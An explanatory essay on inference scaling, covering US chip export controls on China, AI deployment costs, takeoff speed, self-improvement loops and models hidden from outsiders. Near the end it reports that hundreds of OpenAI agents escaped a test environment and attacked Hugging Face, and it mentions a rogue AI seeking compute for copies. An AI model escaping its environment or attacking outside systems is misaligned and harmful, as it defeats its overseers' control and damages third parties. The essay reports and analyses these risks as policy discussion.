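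Companies usually serve users in batches so that the chip fetches the weights only once for the whole batch. As the batch grows, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 outperforms the H20. Long answers keep batches small, though, because each user's cache takes up more memory, so reasoning models suit the H20 better than ordinary chatbots do.

Better software can change which chip is better for a task. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90%, which let older chips produce more. But it also shifted the limit on short and medium-length tasks back towards arithmetic, where the newest chips are strongest. Very long tasks are still limited by memory, according to Somala.

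### Does inference scaling strengthen the case for controls?

In the interview ChinaTalk published in late 2024, host Jordan Schneider argued that inference scaling strengthened the case for export controls, because longer answers tie up more chips. Heim agreed, and added that a developer with too few chips earns less money and collects less user data, and can then afford fewer chips for its next model.

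Heim did not expect quick results from the export controls. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and such a stockpile stays useful for years. He thought the real test might be whether Chinese companies had enough chips to deploy their models widely.

There is also a case that inference scaling makes the controls easier for China to live with. Somala lists the evidence for it:

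- A chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance, so the A100s and H800s that Chinese firms had stockpiled would keep their value.
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.
- Many of China's claimed "10,000-GPU clusters" were really disconnected chips at different sites, a much smaller handicap for inference than for training.

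Somala nevertheless concluded that the United States should tighten its controls and restrict the H20 immediately. Inference chips stay useful for longer than training chips, so each year of delay would leave China with a stock of chips that later rules could not affect. The two views agree on most of the engineering but disagree on whether China can buy, make or keep running enough of the weaker chips.

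Somala's weakest argument is that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than o1, and that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would outweigh having 15 times less hardware. The factor of 27 seems to come from the prices the two companies charged, and OpenAI's price included an unknown profit. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

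The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled chip exports worldwide. As Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China and other adversaries still could not buy them. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each, though orders below about 1,700 H100s were largely exempt and approved data-centre operators could exceed the cap. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

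It did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in, say, Malaysia and using them over the internet. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for a year and a half.

The H20 went through a similar reversal. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, in effect what Somala had asked for. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences.

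In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this into a rule in January 2026, reviewing such sales case by case instead of presumptively refusing them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing of the chips in the United States and a 25% tariff on those that passed through the country. Sales to China also could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

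Washington then licensed far more chips than reached China. Records released by a House committee show approvals for nearly 880,000 AI chips, including AMD's equivalent of the H200 (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). Tencent was approved for 150,000. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and was approved for 75,000. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

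By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which did not want its companies to depend on American chips. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. In November a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

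The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, for the whole chip family that includes the H200. If an H200 cost $20,000, that would pay for 120,000 of them. Nvidia may not yet have booked the rest as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" these licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

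### Closing the rental route

The day before Kress spoke, BIS published a rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The supplier must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, much as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies in 2023.

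The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. BIS maintains that renting computing power to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) called that claim surprising, because the practice had appeared lawful under BIS's enforcement at the time.

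The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very few chips for training, but enough to run a sizeable service. If each H100 runs at 10% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 of them perform 7.5 × 10¹⁶ a second. An average R1 answer of 8,793 tokens takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the chips could produce around 115 answers a second, or ten million a day. They could complete only about 1,750 agent tasks a day if each took 50 million tokens. The rule therefore restricts reasoning models most in the uses that need the most compute.

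The unit also measures arithmetic but not memory, which matters more for inference. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. Inference is easy to spread over separate sites, so a Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. However, BIS can also require a licence by telling a supplier that a particular deal is too risky.

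Suppliers went further than the text required. By late November Dell and Supermicro were telling customers in four South-East Asian countries that Nvidia would not allow their server orders, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Data centres already serving Chinese companies had until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply.

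In early December 2026, US policy still allowed case-by-case H200 sales, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and China had not approved large-scale imports. Smuggling remained a way around both governments' restrictions. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, amid a scandal over a customer that had rented chips to Chinese firms, but had since returned to the job.

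### Were Chinese developers short of chips?

In late 2024, the evidence suggested that Chinese companies were not short of AI chips. Miller pointed out in the first ChinaTalk interview that renting the chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. Apart from ByteDance, China's large internet companies were not increasing their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. Miller thought China might have enough chips, or might have less demand for them. Somala described stocks of chips standing idle after many firms gave up on building their own models.

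By autumn 2026, however, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules ban, cost more than 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million). Sellers on Chinese social media quoted prices similar to those Reuters heard, more than five times the American price, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Some of those listings may have been scams.

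The clearest sign of a shortage of chips for inference is the demand for a weaker card that is legal to export. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly to run models. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5–10% of what they ordered. At that rate the three companies would receive between 150,000 and 300,000 cards, starting in 2027. A year earlier, Chinese buyers showed little interest in a similar card because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped for something better.

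Company statements are harder to interpret. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that reduced access to computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, but that mostly concerns developing models rather than running them for users. Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Both were explaining the new American rule to investors, and neither said it had turned users away. The prices and orders show that chips were scarce, but they don't show how much Chinese services had to ration answers or shorten their models' reasoning.

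Chinese firms rented much of their AI computing power abroad. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* estimated that foreign data centres supplied about 30% of it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated this overseas supply at the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026. Before the new rule, it had expected the supply to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 30% and one-million estimates are right, Chinese firms had the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s, including 2.3 million at home. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added about a quarter to the domestic total, but Beijing chose to go without them.

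### How far Chinese chips filled the gap

Chinese chips are closer to American ones in inference than in training. Somala reports that DeepSeek got Huawei's Ascend 910C to 60% of the H100's inference performance by adapting its software. Beijing's import policy reflected this difference. The Information reported that officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give Chinese processors priority for inference.

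Chinese chips were in short supply. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of the 910C in 2025, along with 300,000 of an older model. By DeepSeek's estimate, a 910C has about 60% of an H100's inference performance, so the 910Cs would equal about 60,000 H100s. The planned total of 400,000 chips was less than half of the million or more H20s that Nvidia made in 2024. By November 2026 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

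American controls account for some of this. In late 2024 the United States extended them to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Heim thought this would hurt Huawei's customers more in deployment than in training, although he doubted that the rule's drafters had said so. Restrictions on chip-making equipment also limit what SMIC can produce. Huawei can link many weaker chips into one powerful system, but its Cloudmatrix 384 costs about $8 million, and each such system uses up more of the scarce supply of chips.

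Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the market differ widely. The Straits Times' analyst put it at 55% for 2025, while Huang has said the restrictions cut it from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huang was talking about data-centre chips, which he had long lobbied to sell more of. The two figures may also cover different periods. Either way, Chinese firms probably would not have ordered millions of Nvidia's workstation cards if domestic chips had been plentiful.

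Chinese chips were therefore good enough for much of the work, but there weren't enough of them to do it all. Somala's warning about the H20 was sound for 2025, when China could still stockpile chips suited to inference. Heim's expectation that the controls would take effect slowly and mainly limit deployment fits 2026 better, although Beijing's import limits make it impossible to say how much of the shortage the American rules caused.

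## Deployment costs and the speed of AI takeoff

A shortage of chips can also limit how suddenly human-level AI changes the world. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last. Ord predicted that if developers get new abilities by using more inference on every task, the first human-level systems will be few and expensive, and takeoff will be slower. If developers instead use the extra inference inside the company to train better models, he predicted that takeoff may come sooner and faster, and outsiders may not see it coming.

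### How many copies the chips can run

A developer can run a frontier model on the same chips that trained it. In 2024, Dario Amodei wrote that those chips could run "millions of instances" of the model, and he expected each to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the number of instances on the computing clusters he projected for about 2027, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Counting AGIs*. According to Ord, the number of copies determines how much a new model affects the world on the day it is ready.

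If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach its level of ability, chips that would have run a million copies can run only 10,000. Ord notes that the developer could instead keep all the copies and run each one 100 times more slowly. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the daily work of ten million people. With the extra inference, the same chips can do the work of only 100,000 people, either with 10,000 copies at ten times human speed or with a million copies at a tenth of human speed.

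That would still be a huge workforce for one company, and the company decides how many chips to give it. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a well-known takeoff scenario, projects that a leading developer will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, the company would get the work of 500,000 people instead of 50 million. But it could raise that to five million by giving the copies 60% of its chips.

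The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With the same share of that memory, they could together run 7 to 51 million frontier agents. So Amodei's "millions" still looks about right for a single company in 2027, even though agents now use far more inference than the chatbots of 2024.

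Ord could fairly reply that the number would have been even higher if the same abilities had come from pre-training. But growth soon offsets the reduction. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, the industry makes up a hundredfold loss in about three years.

### What the first human-level systems might cost

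Ord illustrated the idea with prices in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He supposed that AI needs to reach "GPT-6 level" to transform the world, and that each GPT generation takes about 100 times the compute of the last, so GPT-6 level would take 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. An hour of human-level work might cost $1 if a model reached that level by pre-training, but $10,000 if it got there by inference. Companies would try to hand over all kinds of jobs at once if the work cost $1 an hour, whereas very little might change at first if it cost $10,000.

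His figure roughly matches his old rule of thumb. To replace four orders of magnitude of pre-training, a developer needs 4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 500,000 times the usual amount. The larger pre-trained model would have had about 100 times the parameters, so each of its tokens would have cost 100 times as much. Matching that model through inference therefore costs about 5,000 times as much per answer as running it.

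But a model can't make good use of 500,000 times the inference on most work. The gains Villalobos and Atkinson measured stopped after one or two orders of magnitude on most language tasks, and after five or six even on code and formal proofs. By the same arithmetic, a system using two orders of magnitude more inference would be 20 or 30 times more expensive than its pre-trained equivalent. A $10,000-an-hour system for ordinary office work probably wouldn't exist, because developers would have to improve the underlying model first. That would delay human-level AI, but it would also narrow the gap between its first price and a human wage.

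Ord thought an expensive early version would be useful even if hardly anyone could afford it. At $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly would cost $6 million and could show governments what was coming. Wiblin added that safety researchers could study a model years before it became cheap, and that a rogue AI might not find enough computing power in the world to run the copies it needed. They agreed that these previews are less reliable for the more distant future, since developers may change how they build the models.

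### How long the delay would last

The delay depends on the starting price and on how fast the price falls:

delay in years = log(price ÷ wage) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

Suppose an AI system costs $100 an hour to run and could replace a person who earns $50 an hour. Its cost has to halve to match the wage. If the cost falls tenfold a year, that takes log 2 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would take about 2.3 years.

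The price of a given level of AI performance is often said to fall tenfold a year, but researchers dispute that figure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, so its figures include the cost of long reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software estimate rests on only 21 price points. The 5-to-10 range covers only the models that offered the best score for the money. Across all models, prices fell at little more than half that rate.

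Prices fell fastest for the best performance. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A new human-level system would start at the top of the performance range, so its price might fall faster than average.

In early 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of having AI do a given task falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. At those rates the same job would cost $500 after two to three years. In September 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate to 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, measured since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

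The slowest estimate of the price decline comes from Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a price index for the whole market, much as statistical agencies do for computers. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a more capable one at a similar price, so an index that only follows each model's own price hardly moves. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores and tracked the price per token at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the scores, and leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, give central estimates from about 29% to 59%.

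| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay from $100 an hour | Delay from $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 3.3 years |
| Zhu, fastest central estimate | 2.4-fold | 9 months | 6 years |
| Zhu, main estimate | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 10 years |

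An employer comparing AI with a $50 wage wants the cheapest system that can do the job and pays for finished work. The top three rows therefore fit the question better than Zhu's index, which averages over everything on sale and counts tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This isn't evidence that the price stayed flat, because the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

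One of Zhu's findings does count against Ord, who pictured the price halving every few months and new groups of users joining at each step. In Zhu's data, half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. If human-level AI follows that pattern, it could cost more than human workers for months and then become cheaper than them with a single release.

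Prices may also stop falling. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The rest came from cheaper chips and from companies accepting smaller profit margins, which can shrink only so far. Ord told Wiblin that prices will hit a floor, possibly while AI is still too expensive for almost all tasks. Wiblin found it encouraging that human brains use so little energy. Ord agreed that this leaves a lot of room for improvement, but thought that reaching such efficiency might take a different kind of AI.

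### The rising price of the best systems

Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the best models get more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3 to 18 times each year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference.

In December 2025, Ord asked the same question about agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It runs each agent until more compute stops helping, so its headline figures don't account for cost. Ord used a METR chart of performance against cost to calculate how much each agent costs to do work that would take a person an hour. A human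 engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour.

| Agent | Cost per hour of human work at its cheapest | Cost per hour on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | not stated | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

So at the limit of its ability, o3 cost more than an engineer. Each attempt at a 1.5-hour task cost about $525, against $180 for the engineer, and o3 failed half the time. If the buyer can spot failures for free and try again, each success costs about $1,050, nearly six times the engineer's price. This matched the situation Ord had predicted in February, at least for one agent and one kind of work. The gap closes in about nine months if the agent's cost falls tenfold a year, and in about 13 months if it falls fivefold.

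Ord called his evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR may have estimated OpenAI's prices from o1, which could make its models look several times more expensive than they were. He also had no trend by release date. Even so, he concluded that the cost per hour was probably rising, so practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's headline results.

Affordable AI can fall further behind the best AI each year even as prices drop. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, but each year's best ability starts out three times as expensive as the last, the wait for a cheap version grows by log 3 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.48 years every year, and affordable AI advances at about two-thirds of the speed of the best AI. If the starting price rises 18-fold a year, affordable AI advances at less than half the speed. This calculation overstates the lag when agents take on longer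 jobs, because a longer job also saves more in wages, a point Redwood Research made about inference scaling.

On this evidence, costly inference delays the spread of each new ability by months, or perhaps a few years for the most expensive ones. It slows developers much less when they use a system in-house to build the next one.

### Amplification and distillation

Ord's case for a faster takeoff starts from that kind of internal use and takes AlphaGo Zero as its template. DeepMind improved the program by repeating two steps. It used the network in a search to find better moves than the network could choose alone, which Ord calls amplification, and then trained the network to predict those moves, which he calls distillation.

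After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to nil. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get closer to what its own search would choose. Ord estimated that this took 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games, which works out at about 50 minutes a round.

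For a language model, amplification would mean letting it reason at length, and distillation would mean training a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had independently proposed a similar loop in 2017. If the loop worked, it would remove the protection that high prices give, because an ability that cost 100 times too much would become cheap after one round of training. The delay would last as long as that round, however slowly market prices were falling.

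Each round of training took AlphaGo Zero 50 minutes, but would take a language model far longer. If a round took a month, 1,160 rounds would take 97 years, so a developer would need much shorter rounds or much larger gains from each. Ord thought rounds could be considerably shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. He also listed ways the loop could fail, including rounds that take too long and engineering problems that take years to solve. The loop might also work only where a computer can check the answer, which would produce systems that are superhuman at mathematics and programming but ordinary at everything else.

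The closest public example is probably DeepSeek's set of small models trained on R1's answers. They learned much of R1's skill in mathematics, but they also reasoned at length, as R1 does. DeepSeek had fitted the ability into smaller models, whereas the AlphaGo Zero loop needs a model that no longer has to reason for so long.

A milder possibility is that developers use reasoning models to write better pre-training data. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as GPT-4 learned from, so Ord thought that high-quality text was scarce, rather than text in general. Court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a library of pirated books, because it could not reach GPT-4's level otherwise. A reasoning model could write proofs and programs and keep the ones that pass a test, or draft and edit essays and keep the best. It could also filter out poor documents written by people. Ord expected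 this to restart pre-training scaling, which is a much smaller change than a self-reinforcing loop.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI can also accelerate its own development by doing the research. Evidence from outside the leading companies suggests that by late 2026 it helped a lot but could not yet take over the research. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and development, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of overall capability. Epoch AI's work is mostly analysis, so the result may not apply to writing code inside OpenAI or Anthropic, where programs can check more of the output.

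Even full automation might not produce a sudden takeoff. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argued that progress could stall on the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual researchers, coordinating them and combining their results. This difficulty would also make the number of copies matter less. If research output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, cutting a million copies to 10,000 would reduce output tenfold rather than a hundredfold. If Trammell is right, costly inference slows research less than Ord's numbers suggest, but cheap inference also speeds it up less.

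Past progress also required a rapidly growing number of people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of roughly 140% a year in the staff of AI laboratories since ChatGPT. Over part of that time, better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. Once companies can't keep more than doubling their staff every year, the first automated researchers might therefore only maintain that rate of progress.

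Another estimate in the same paper is more discouraging for a takeoff driven by software alone. It attributes most of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to methods that help only at larger scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain to methods that do not depend on scale. If that is right, automated researchers would need ever larger computers to benefit much from their discoveries. This estimate is much lower than the paper's other measures of efficiency and gets a sixth of the weight in the paper's average. Half the weight goes to falling inference prices, because the paper treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure.

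The economic loop that Ord described, in which AI earns money that buys more chips, can start before AI reaches human level. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults for Epoch AI, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. AI is already cheap enough to replace some human work, and investors are paying for the chips well before AI can replace most human work.

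### Models that outsiders cannot see

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the public used to know more or less what AI companies had, because anyone could use the same model as the staff or would get it within a few months. Inference scaling makes this less true, even if a company trains nothing new. The company could run its existing model with a million times the usual inference on a few important problems, and its total computing use would barely change. Ord worried most that the company itself, or the government of the country where it is based, might do this.

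He expected inference-during-training to hide even more. A company could improve its best model over many rounds while selling an older one. Governments wouldn't know whether progress was accelerating, and the public would have no chance to try the new systems and reconsider what rules it wanted. The eventual release would then be a bigger shock.

Companies also have reasons to publicize their most capable models. In 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3 about four months before it sold a version to customers, so people saw what it could do while it was still very expensive to use, much as Ord had hoped. At the time, the best results helped attract customers and investors and carried few legal consequences.

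The incidents of 2026 fit his warning better. The public learned what OpenAI's agents could do in a test environment because hundreds of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and the European Commission complained that it had heard about some incidents from the press. These cases show that outsiders can be months behind on what a company's agents can do, but not that any company had a secret model far more capable than those on sale.

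Outside testers can't settle that question, because they mostly test what companies give them. If OpenAI or Anthropic had something much stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, Epoch AI's November ranking would look the same. Ord wanted governments to make companies disclose what their systems can do now and what they plan to add soon. California's law partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but it doesn't require them to report how quickly those models are improving.
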